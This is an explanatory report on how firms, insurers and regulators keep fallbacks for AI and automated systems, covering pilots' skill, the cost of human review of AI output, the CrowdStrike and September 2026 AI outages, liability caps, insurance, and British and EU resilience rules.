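Unlike a generator, a trained worker can leave for another company. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose workers cannot leave picks a level of skill that is good enough for emergencies. It gives the most practice to the least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and their wages rise least as they improve. The firm cuts practice as the AI becomes more reliable, but not as it becomes more capable, since capability does not change how often workers have to take over.

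The model then adds a second, identical firm, and workers choose between the two. Both firms pay the same wage for the same skill, as salary bands often require, so the practice a job offers is their main way to compete for staff. Each firm bears the cost of its own training, but its rival may get the benefit. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that this would stop firms from paying for general training. In the model, if workers give little thought to how much skill a job builds, both firms provide less practice than a single firm would.

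If workers care more about their future skills, firms can attract them by offering practice. Firms then give most of it to the best workers among those the AI still outperforms, because extra skill raises those workers' future wages the most. In this case, a more capable AI leads to more practice, since workers have more to learn from it. Workers may still be a poor backup, because the weaker ones, who get little practice, may be on duty when the AI fails.

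Two identical firms can also end up with opposite policies. In one numerical example, one firm gives its workers as much practice as possible and the other gives none. The firm that gives none earns more per worker (7.73, compared with 7.47) because some of the workers trained by the other firm later join it. If every firm had to provide the same practice, none could gain this way.

### Paying people to stay watchful

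Skilled staff also have to stay attentive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that motivating people to check an AI's work gets more expensive as the AI improves, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder*. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a worker reviews an AI's answers, and a careful check takes $1 of effort and catches every mistake. The employer cannot see the effort, so it pays for each correct answer. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a worker who approves everything is right 90% of the time. Checking raises the worker's chance of being paid by only 10 percentage points, so the payment has to be at least $10 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile. The minimum rises to $100 if the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and to $1,000 at 0.1%. The employer pays this for almost every answer,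 including all those the AI got right by itself.

An employer may therefore decide not to have people check the AI's work and accept occasional failures. It may even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. It could also choose a system with predictable weaknesses, so that people know which answers to check and which to accept unchecked.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved that the problem affects every payment rule based only on the accuracy of the final answers, including bonuses for high average scores. Under complicated rules, the cost could rise much more slowly than in the example, but it still grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

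One proposed solution is for the employer to deliberately give workers a wrong AI answer in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus when they correct it. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a $20 bonus is worth an expected $1 per task, which makes a $1 check worthwhile however good the AI becomes. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine.

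The method works only if workers cannot tell planted errors from real ones. The employer must also know the correct answers to the planted tasks. Workers can become good at finding the kinds of error the employer plants while still missing unfamiliar ones. Yin and colleagues designed the method for work such as labelling data, where an employer can easily insert tasks. It keeps people attentive while the AI is running but does not show whether they could do the whole job if the AI stopped.

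### Airline pilots as a required backup

Airlines have relied on automation for decades, but regulators still require a human backup. Under American and European rules, an airliner needs at least two pilots, and long flights carry a third or fourth so the crew can rest. One pilot flies while the other monitors, and either can take over if the other falls ill. Both also back up the autopilot, which does most of the flying on a typical trip.

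A second pilot may be as out of practice as the first. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but one of the pilots pulled its nose up until the wings lost lift. All 228 people on board died. The flight's three pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. Heavy use of automation can be a common-cause failure in this sense, since it weakens the skills of every member of the crew.

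Simulator tests cited by Gan and Gan suggest that airline pilots keep their physical control of an aircraft better than the mental skills needed to fly it manually. Gan and Gan also cite evidence from 126 randomly chosen pilots, whose recent flying practice predicted how well they flew a manual approach better than their total experience did. A veteran who seldom flies by hand may therefore be a worse backup than a junior colleague who does so often.

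In 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in ordinary flights and training. In 2016 the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had no process for making sure pilots who use automation stay proficient at manual flying, and could not easily tell how often they practised it. The FAA's binding rule on recent experience requires only three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

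American nuclear reactor operators must do more to keep their active status. They must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. They also take an operating test every year. These rules ensure that operators practise, but the number of shifts does not by itself show how well someone would handle a rare fault.

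Simulators let pilots practise emergencies that most of them will never face in the air. European airlines must check each pilot's proficiency every six months, usually in a simulator. In a simulator, learning does not depend on the failure rate in the formula above, because an instructor can trigger an engine fire whenever the crew needs to practise handling one.

Simulator practice costs far less than a second pilot. The following figures are invented. An airline has 200 aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year and carry 150 passengers on two-hour flights. If a second pilot costs $200 an hour, including training and benefits, the airline spends $160 million a year on second pilots, or $2.67 per passenger. Its 2,000 pilots each spend 16 hours a year in a simulator. If two pilots share a simulator that costs $500 an hour and both receive their normal pay, doubling that time would cost about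 $14 million a year, or 24 cents per passenger.

Passengers pay for the second pilot through their fares. Airlines typically earn less than $10 of profit per passenger, so an airline that could drop the second pilot while its rivals kept theirs would gain a significant advantage. The rule requiring two pilots raises every airline's costs in much the same way, so no airline can undercut its rivals by dropping the second pilot.

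### The case for smaller crews

Aircraft makers and some airlines have argued that better automation makes part of this spending unnecessary. They have focused on long flights, where one pilot could watch the controls during the cruise while the other slept. Airbus and Cathay Pacific worked on such a plan for the A350. It would let two pilots fly routes that now need three or four. Supporters point out that little happens during most of a cruise and that pilots make mistakes. Since 2020, regulators have also approved a system that can automatically land a small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated.

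Their view has some historical support. Airliners once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Pilots' unions opposed removing the engineer, but an American presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two people could fly the new generation of jets safely. Flying has become much safer since then. Keeping every job that was once useful would have made travel more expensive for little benefit.

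The second pilot in the example above costs $400 per flight. If a crash killed 150 people, and society values preventing each death at about $13 million, close to the figure American transport officials use, the loss would be about $2 billion. By this rough calculation, the second pilot would have to prevent one such crash in every five million flights to justify the cost. Airliners now have roughly one fatal accident in several million flights, so the second pilot is worth paying for if removing one would about double the risk. Measuring a change that small would take many years of flights, and passengers would bear the risk in the meantime.

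In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its study of one-pilot cruising, in which one pilot flies while the other rests. It concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. The resting pilot might need several minutes to become fully alert after waking. The controls would also be unattended whenever the lone pilot went to the toilet.

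In February 2024, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa airliner bound for Seville lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit. The autopilot kept the aircraft steady for about ten minutes with nobody in control, until the captain got back in and diverted to Madrid. The incident showed that the danger of smaller crews is real, because the flight needed the other pilot to land it, though supporters of such crews can point out that the autopilot worked well.

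EASA did not go ahead with rules to allow one-pilot cruising and turned instead to research on cockpit technology that could help existing crews. Its approach put the burden of proof on the companies that wanted to remove the backup. The United States, by contrast, closed Loran-C before officials had finished studying whether GPS needed a backup.

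## CrowdStrike, AI outages and the use of liability and insurance

Airlines buy much of their software from suppliers that also serve thousands of other firms. When one of these suppliers fails, its customers all stop work at once, and so do many of the firms that might have helped them. A law that made suppliers pay for all the damage would give them a reason to pay for backups and their insurers a reason to check those backups. In practice, contracts and insurance policies leave customers to pay for most of the damage.

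### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows and starts with the machine, which makes it hard for malicious software to switch it off. CrowdStrike frequently sends it files with new descriptions of threats. On 19 July 2024, shortly after midnight in New York, one of these files caused Falcon to look for a 21st piece of information in a list of only 20. Falcon tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

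CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Most of the machines could not download the fix, because they crashed each time they restarted. Someone usually had to go to each machine, start it in a special mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a 48-digit recovery key, which some firms kept on servers that had crashed too.

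If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing all the machines took more than two million hours, a year's work for about 1,000 technicians. Firms employ enough technicians for ordinary faults, just as Waymo employed enough remote workers for ordinary evenings. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the machines were running again after ten days.

Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion in the CrowdStrike outage. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, because large companies' policies had high deductibles and low limits compared with the losses. The estimate leaves out smaller firms and the public. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. CrowdStrike objected that they had not confirmed which of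 those hospitals used its software.

### Delta's lawsuit

Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and took days longer to recover than its main rivals. Its chief executive said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. The failure disrupted travel for 1.4 million passengers and cost the airline $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to a report carried by the Australian radio station 2LT.

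Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let the company try to prove gross negligence, meaning a serious lack of basic care. Gizmodo quoted her as saying that, according to Delta, a test on one computer would have revealed the error. She also let the company pursue a claim that CrowdStrike had changed Delta's computers without permission.

News outlets disagreed about how good the ruling was for Delta. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that the airline could pursue much of its case. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised the fraud and product-liability claims that the judge dismissed, and said the contract would probably cap any damages. The judge decided which claims could go forward but did not rule on whether CrowdStrike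 was to blame.

The cap on damages matters more than the number of claims. CrowdStrike's lawyer said he expected the court either to find Delta's case weak or to limit damages to a few million dollars. With a limit of $5 million, CrowdStrike would owe one cent for every dollar Delta lost. Courts in many American states do not apply such limits to gross negligence, so that claim is very important to Delta. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity executive, told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages.

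Passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike. Some sued the company anyway, but in June 2025 a federal judge dismissed their case because federal airline law blocked it. Other passengers are suing Delta, saying it wrongly refused them full refunds.

### The overlapping AI outages of September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages. Walker (2026) pointed out in *Widespread AI outage underway* that each often has problems, but it is unusual for all three to fail at once.

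Times in the table are in US Eastern Time. Claude's times come from a copy of Anthropic's status page in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times of OpenAI's routing error, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows when OpenAI closed the incident. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* gives the recorded length of Grok's outage, three hours and 37 minutes, and the time by which all three services had recovered. Grok's times are worked out from these two figures.

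| Service | Start | End | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:26 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | about 9:30 a.m. | about 1:07 p.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT | 10:43 a.m. | Fix at 11:17 a.m., incident closed at 12:55 p.m. | A routing error |

All three therefore had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, and perhaps for an hour and a half, though many users could still reach some of the services.

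Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its computers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to use all the capacity of a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. But SpaceXAI did not name the partners, and Anthropic did not say where its infrastructure had failed.

No public information connects ChatGPT's routing error to Memphis. Some early reports blamed Microsoft's cloud or Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. ITPro found that none of the three largest cloud companies had reported downtime, and Cloudflare told ITPro its services were working normally.

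On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file in Cloudflare's network caused a shared failure that took down ChatGPT, the social network X, and the websites of New Jersey's transit authority and FERC, the federal energy regulator (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Older networks can fail in the same way. On 13 November 2026, the FAA halted flights across the United States because of a technical problem, according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. AI was not the cause. Berger and Rose (2026) report in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* that early findings pointed to a contractor's work on old equipment.

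### How often AI services fail

Ookla, which owns the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counts a day as a major disruption when a service receives more than ten times its usual number of problem reports from American users. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

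Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, and the other three services accounted for the remaining 12. Ookla defined a service's usual number of reports as its median from January 2025 to April 2026, and Claude received almost no reports in early 2025, when it had fewer users. Claude's growth could therefore explain part of the increase. ChatGPT received fewer reports on a typical day in April 2026 than a year earlier.

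The companies' own uptime figures measure reliability more directly. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic's service for software developers was available 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April, or about 20 hours of disruption. By early September the figure had risen to 99.5%, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

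### What a second AI supplier is worth

A firm that depends on an AI service might sign up with a second one as a backup. Suppose each service is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), which is less than an hour a year.

Now suppose that half of each service's downtime has a shared cause, such as a data centre or network that both use. Let *s* be the share of time when the shared cause stops both services, and *q* the chance that either one fails by itself the rest of the time. Both are down for

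*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*²

If *s* is 0.5%, *q* must also be about 0.5% for each service to be down 1% of the time. Both are then down for about 0.5025% of the time, roughly fifty times as much as before.

| Arrangement | Time with no AI service | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1% | 88 |
| Two independent suppliers | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two suppliers with a shared cause | 0.5025% | 44 |
| Three suppliers with the same shared cause | 0.5% | 44 |

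Suppose an hour without AI costs the firm $1,000, and a second supplier costs $60,000 a year, including the engineers who keep the switchover working. An independent second supplier is worth buying because it saves almost $87,000 a year. One with the shared cause saves less than $44,000, so the firm would lose money on it. A third supplier with the same shared cause would prevent only about 13 more minutes of outage a year.

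Reported figures suggest that AI outages may not be independent. Notebookcheck gives availability over 90 days as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. If their failures were independent, both would be down together for about three minutes in 90 days, and an overlap of 34 minutes would occur about once every three years. On the morning of 3 September, their outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes. This single overlap could still be a coincidence, and status pages count partial failures in different ways.

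Google reported no outage of Gemini that morning, so a firm with Gemini as its backup could probably have kept working. But customers can rarely find out which services share a data centre or network. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, advises software teams to choose a backup that runs on different infrastructure, test it beforehand and make sure they can switch without rewriting code. A small AI model on the firm's own computers would meet these conditions. He adds that three hours of downtime do not justify rebuilding a company's systems. That is sensible for a software team, which can catch up in the afternoon, but a hospital may need a fallback that works within minutes.

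### Whether liability could pay for fallbacks

Full liability would make a supplier treat the losses it causes others as its own. Officials would not have to decide which backup the supplier needed, because it could look for the cheapest way to prevent the damage, such as more testing, a spare system or help for customers who keep manual procedures.

Liability caps remove most of this incentive. Suppose a software supplier has a 2% chance each year of sending out an update that costs its customers $5.4 billion. Trying each update on a few machines first would cost $20 million a year and prevent nearly all of that loss, saving customers an expected sum of nearly $108 million a year. If the supplier's contracts cap compensation at 1% of the damage, it would save only about $1.1 million a year in expected payouts.

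Suppliers also fear losing customers. CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value in about two weeks, though they had recovered by early 2025. The company has since begun releasing these updates in stages, so that a faulty one should reach only some machines before engineers notice. Reputation can therefore partly substitute for liability, at least when everyone can see who caused the failure and customers can go elsewhere.

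There is also a good argument for caps. A supplier that charges an airline a few million dollars a year can't easily estimate what a day of cancelled flights would cost, and it would have to raise prices for every customer to cover the risk. Customers can also limit their own losses. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta disputes this. Still, an airline that could recover all its losses from its supplier would have less reason to keep its own fallbacks. A higher cap, perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the customer's loss, would give both sides a reason to prepare.

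Higher liability caps would let Delta recover more from CrowdStrike, but they would not compensate people outside the contract, such as a passenger who missed a funeral.

Even with unlimited liability, claimants can't collect more than the supplier has. CrowdStrike's revenue in its last full year before the failure was about $3.1 billion, well below Parametrix's estimate of the damage. A small AI company would have far less to lose, and its owners could walk away from a large claim, like the owners of the undercapitalised water utility in the first section.

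Customers must also be able to prove that something went wrong. An outage is obvious, but a wrong answer from an AI may look just like a right one. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, studies firms that use AI to produce expert work, such as legal advice, and promise to pay if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a mistake would cost the client $100,000 and the client can prove four out of five mistakes. The promised payment must be $125,000 to cover the average loss. In general, it must be at least

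*v* / θ

where *v* is the client's loss and θ is the chance that the client can prove a mistake.

Clients may use AI to check the work, and their AI may make the same mistakes. Bauer cites research on more than 350 language models which found, in one set of tests, that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If shared mistakes cut the chance of proof from 80% to 48%, the promised payment must rise to about $208,000. The firm may not have that much money, and American courts often refuse to enforce an agreed payment far above the real loss. Bauer has not estimated these effects from real contracts. He adds that the problem is small where a mechanical test can show whether the work is correct, as with a formal proof.

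### How insurers price a backup

Insurance turns a rare loss into a yearly bill, which can make a backup easier to justify. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year of an AI failure that costs it $10 million. An insurer expects to pay $200,000 a year in claims and charges $260,000 to cover those claims, its expenses and its profit. If a tested manual fallback would halve the loss, the premium should fall to $130,000. A fallback that costs $100,000 a year would then save the firm a net $30,000 a year from the first year, so even a manager who expects to leave before anything fails has a reason to fund it.

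But the price of insurance for a firm's own losses does not reflect what its customers lose. An insurer has to consider customers' losses only if it covers the firm's liability and the law makes the firm pay for them. Capping liability therefore reduces both the premium discount for having a backup and an uninsured firm's incentive to buy one.

Many policies also exclude short outages, because cover for lost income typically starts after a waiting period of around eight to twelve hours. Most firms therefore could not have claimed for the September outages. Payment for a longer failure can take years. Southwest Airlines had a three-day computer failure in 2016 and was still arguing with an insurer over the costs in January 2026, when a judge sided with the airline, according to Crowell & Moring.

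An insurer can offer a fair discount for a backup only if it knows the backup works. American boiler insurers have inspected customers' equipment since the 1860s. More recently, after ransomware claims rose, many cyber insurers refused to cover firms that protected important accounts with only a password. Checking whether a firm's staff could still do a job without AI is harder, because skills fade with disuse and an inspector can't see them directly.

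### Why more insurance money may not preserve skill

*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models what happens when insurers don't make such checks. A client can't tell from a well-written report whether the firm's staff would have caught a mistake by its AI. The firm can show confidence in its staff by promising compensation, because a firm with skilled staff expects to pay it less often.

Suppose the AI fails on 10% of jobs and the firm promises to pay $100,000 for each failure that its staff do not correct. If a skilled team corrects 80% of failures, the firm pays an average of $2,000 per job. If an unskilled team corrects 20%, it pays $8,000. Spending $4,000 per job to keep staff in practice is then worthwhile, because it saves $6,000 in payouts.

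Suppose an insurer takes over both firms' promises without inspecting either firm. It charges each $5,000 per job, the average of their two costs. Staff skill no longer affects what a firm pays, so neither has a financial reason to spend $4,000 on practice. An insurer that inspected both teams would charge one firm $2,000 and the other $8,000, which would give them a financial reason to practice again.

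Bauer derives a limit on how far such promises can help clients identify skilled firms. Let *W* be the firm's own money available for compensation, *K* the insurer's money, *q* the chance that an inspection reveals how skilled the staff are, and λ the insurer's markup on expected claims. The range of contract sizes for which one promise can separate skilled firms from unskilled ones is proportional to, at most,

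*W* + (1 + λ)*qK*

If the firm has $1 million, the insurer has $10 million and the markup is 20%, this sum is $1 million without inspection, $7 million if inspections reveal the truth half the time, and $13 million if they always do. Without inspection, doubling the insurer's money leaves the sum at $1 million. The extra money can shift the range towards larger contracts but does not widen it.

The result is plausible, but it comes from a theoretical working paper and has not been tested on real policies. The paper's sole author also runs a consultancy that sells compliance advice. Bauer suggests that insurers could examine training logs, drills and staff rosters, but these might not show how a team would handle a rare failure. The insurer would also pay for the inspections, while clients would get part of the benefit. If clients could see the results, they could judge the firms directly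 and might not need the promise.

### Losses that strike everyone together

Insurers rely on most customers having no loss in a given year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years, so the insurer can manage with $10 million of capital on top of the premiums it collects for expected claims.

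If all 1,000 firms depend on one AI supplier and each loses $1 million at the same time, the average total loss is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so it needs $990 million of extra capital. If investors want an additional 6% a year for putting that money at risk, the extra capital costs $59.4 million a year. Each firm's premium rises from $10,600 to $69,400, not counting the insurer's expenses.

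High premiums would give firms a strong reason to keep a non-AI fallback. A firm with one would not share in the common loss and could save most of its premium, while a second AI supplier with the same weakness would save it little. But insurers often refuse to cover such risks, and then no firm gets a discount for its backup. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single AI supplier's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

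From January 2026, insurers could use standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the American industry, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote its own broader exclusion. These clauses are optional. General liability policies mainly cover injury, damaged property and certain other harms, so they would not have paid for most outages even without these exclusions. The exclusions matter more for a business whose AI gives advice that injures someone.

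Bauer (*Three Ceilings*) calculated how the exclusions could affect promises of compensation in 24 combinations of country and type of work. With the exclusions, lack of money was the main limit in 11 combinations, up from three, though these results depend on his assumptions about how much firms can pay. Other insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI liability, but with limits in the tens of millions of dollars for each organisation. Delta says it alone lost about $500 million in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage.

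### Proposals for a public backstop

Governments can cover the part of a shared loss that is too large for private insurers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers excluded terrorism. In 2002 Congress passed a law that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and promises federal money after a very large attack. Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its yearly premiums in the relevant lines of business, and the government then pays 80% of the rest, up to a national limit of $100 billion. In 2022 GAO recommended that federal officials assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks needed a similar arrangement.

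Whether such a scheme would encourage backups depends on what the government charges. If the government paid everything above the first $100 million of the $1 billion loss in the example, its expected cost would be $9 million a year, or $9,000 per firm.

| Arrangement for the shared loss | Yearly cost to each firm |
|---|---|
| Private insurance only | $69,400 |
| Public backstop, with firms charged its expected cost | $15,940 |
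| Free public backstop | $6,940 |

A non-AI fallback that costs $8,000 a year is worth having if it prevents the whole expected loss of $10,000. A firm that could drop its insurance would buy the fallback in the first two cases. With a free backstop, it would keep the insurance and leave taxpayers with the risk. The government would also have to charge less to firms with a working fallback, so it would have the same trouble as a private insurer in checking which fallbacks work.

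American nuclear law offers a different model, in which the industry funds much of the compensation for its own accidents. Each reactor's owner must buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, bringing the total available to about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to want the others to run their plants safely. In 2024, the researcher Cristian Trout proposed that AI developers face compulsory insurance and a similar form of limited liability for catastrophic losses.

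A shared fund would be harder to organise for AI. The United States has about 95 reactors, and after an accident at one, most of the others could still earn money and contribute. Only a few companies supply the leading AI models, and a failure that hit several models at once would also hit the companies that were supposed to pay.

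## Rules that oblige banks and shops to keep fallbacks

Liability and insurance encourage backups only by putting a price on failure. A regulator can instead require the backup itself, as aviation regulators do when they require two pilots. Such a mandate needs no public money, because firms buy the backup and recover the cost from their customers.

Suppose ten banks have a million customers each, and a fallback would cost each bank £3 million a year. Each year it would save the bank £1 million and its customers £4 million in expected losses. A bank that buys it alone must take the remaining £2 million out of its profits or charge each customer £2 more than its rivals. Few people choose a bank for its behaviour in a rare emergency, so no bank wants to go first. If a regulator makes all ten buy the fallback, they can all charge £2 more without losing customers to one another, and each customer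 gets protection worth £4.

Such a rule works only if it covers every competitor and the backup is worth its cost. If the fallback saved each customer only £1, the rule would leave each customer £1 a year worse off, and the loss would not appear in any public budget.

### Britain's impact tolerances

British banks and insurers have had to follow rules on operational resilience since 31 March 2022. A firm starts by listing its important business services, such as letting customers make payments. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* explains that the firm must then consider how a disruption would affect others, not just its own commercial interests. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, pointed out that an outage can disrupt payments and leave other institutions short of ready money.

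The firm then identifies the people, technology and suppliers each service needs, and sets an impact tolerance, which is the longest disruption the firm may allow under its regulator's rules. For ordinary customers, the limit is the point of intolerable harm, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) defines as harm they cannot easily recover from, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA issues final set of rules to improve operational resilience*. Finally, the firm tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible events.

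A bank might decide, for example, that customers can manage for 24 hours without transfers but would start to miss rent payments after that. If a test shows that it needs 40 hours to restart its system, it has to find a remedy, which could be speeding up the restart, buying a second system or training staff to process urgent payments by hand. The rules let the bank choose the cheapest option, which avoids the problem with California's proposed staffing ratio for robotaxis. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, expects firms to act on any weakness they find and is unlikely to accept a complicated business model as an excuse.

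### The Barclays outage of January 2025

On 31 January 2025, Barclays' mainframe computers slowed sharply. It was payday for many workers and the deadline for filing British tax returns. The outage lasted several days, and more than half of the online payments customers attempted during it failed. Barclays said customers could still use their cards and withdraw cash, so they had a fallback for buying food but not for paying a tax bill or completing a house purchase.

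The outage came two months before firms had to be able to stay within their tolerances, at the end of a three-year transition. By then Barclays should have identified its important services, set tolerances for them and begun testing. This preparation may have shortened the outage, but outsiders can't tell. Banks give their self-assessments to regulators on request and do not have to publish their tolerances, so customers did not know how long an outage Barclays considered acceptable.

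Much of what the public learned came from Parliament's Treasury Committee, which asked nine large banks and building societies about their system failures. The firms reported 158 failures between January 2023 and February 2025, lasting at least 803 hours in total, or about five hours each. A bank with a 24-hour tolerance could have a five-hour failure every month without exceeding it. The rules allow for some failures and are meant to prevent the worst harm, so a series of short outages does not by itself mean that the rules aren't working.

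The rules also set no automatic payment for customers. Barclays expected to pay £5 million to £7.5 million in compensation for the January outage, less than 0.1% of its profit for 2024. Regulators can impose much larger fines, but these can take years. In 2022 they fined another bank, TSB, £48.65 million for a failed computer migration that had locked many customers out of their accounts in 2018, more than four years earlier.

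### The EU's rules and the suppliers that banks share

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, sets more detailed rules for banks. Banks must keep spare computing capacity and test their continuity plans at least once a year. The most important firms must also let specialists attack their live systems, normally every three years. For suppliers that support critical functions, a bank needs an exit plan for moving the work elsewhere. Such a plan is useful when a supplier goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but much less so in a sudden outage, because moving a large bank's systems to another cloud company can take months or years.

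Banks that follow all these rules may still fail together if they use the same supplier. European regulators therefore oversee some suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how regulators collected financial firms' registers of technology contracts, then chose suppliers by assessing how important each was and how easily its customers could replace it. In November 2025 they named 19 companies for this oversight, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

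Britain took longer. In 2021 the Financial Policy Committee warned that reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament created the powers for this oversight in 2023. In October 2025, before the Treasury had used them, a fault at Amazon Web Services in Virginia disrupted the apps of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. The Treasury then designated the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and oversight began on 13 July 2026.

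These suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and communicate openly with regulators and customers during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans. That division makes sense, since Amazon can make its data centres more reliable but can't decide how a bank should operate when they are down.

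Neither the first European list nor the British one includes a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told MPs that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if its failure would threaten financial stability.

### How regulators test for AI

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused regulators of a "wait and see" approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). Breeden rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), saying that the Bank was already working AI into its cyber and operational tests and that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system.

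A survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October partly supports her. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the firms that answered the full survey used AI agents, software that can carry out tasks for its user, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use them within a year for sensitive work such as starting payments or executing trades. Losing its AI agents today would probably disrupt a bank's coding and office work more than its ability to move money.

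However, the same survey found that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, although different firms answered the two surveys. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of firms' reported relationships with such providers. A faulty update from a shared supplier could reach many banks at once, as CrowdStrike's did.

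The Bank of England has begun to test how firms would cope with shared failures. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a 2026 exercise on the loss of a cloud provider. Participation is voluntary, and the Bank will publish general findings in summer 2027. The 2027 test will include a scenario involving the most advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

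The 2027 plans appear to focus on attackers who use AI rather than on the loss of an AI service that a bank needs. A bank could pass a test of its defences without knowing whether its staff could approve loans or investigate suspected fraud by hand. The cloud exercise is more relevant because many AI services run in the cloud, but a supplier might also withdraw an AI model while the cloud keeps working. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, notes that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once.

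### Cash in Sweden and Norway

Cash is a simple fallback for digital payments, because a shop can accept a banknote without a bank's computer approving the sale or an AI checking it for fraud. In 2010 about 40% of Swedes told the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, that they had paid for their latest purchase in cash. By 2022 the share had fallen to 8%. In Norway, cash now makes up about 3% of payments in shops.

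Customers liked cards and the phone apps Swish and Vipps, which banks had created. Banks stopped handling cash at most branches, which saved them the cost of guards, vans and counting machines and reduced the risk of robbery. Swedish shops could also refuse cash if they told customers beforehand, for example with a sign at the door.

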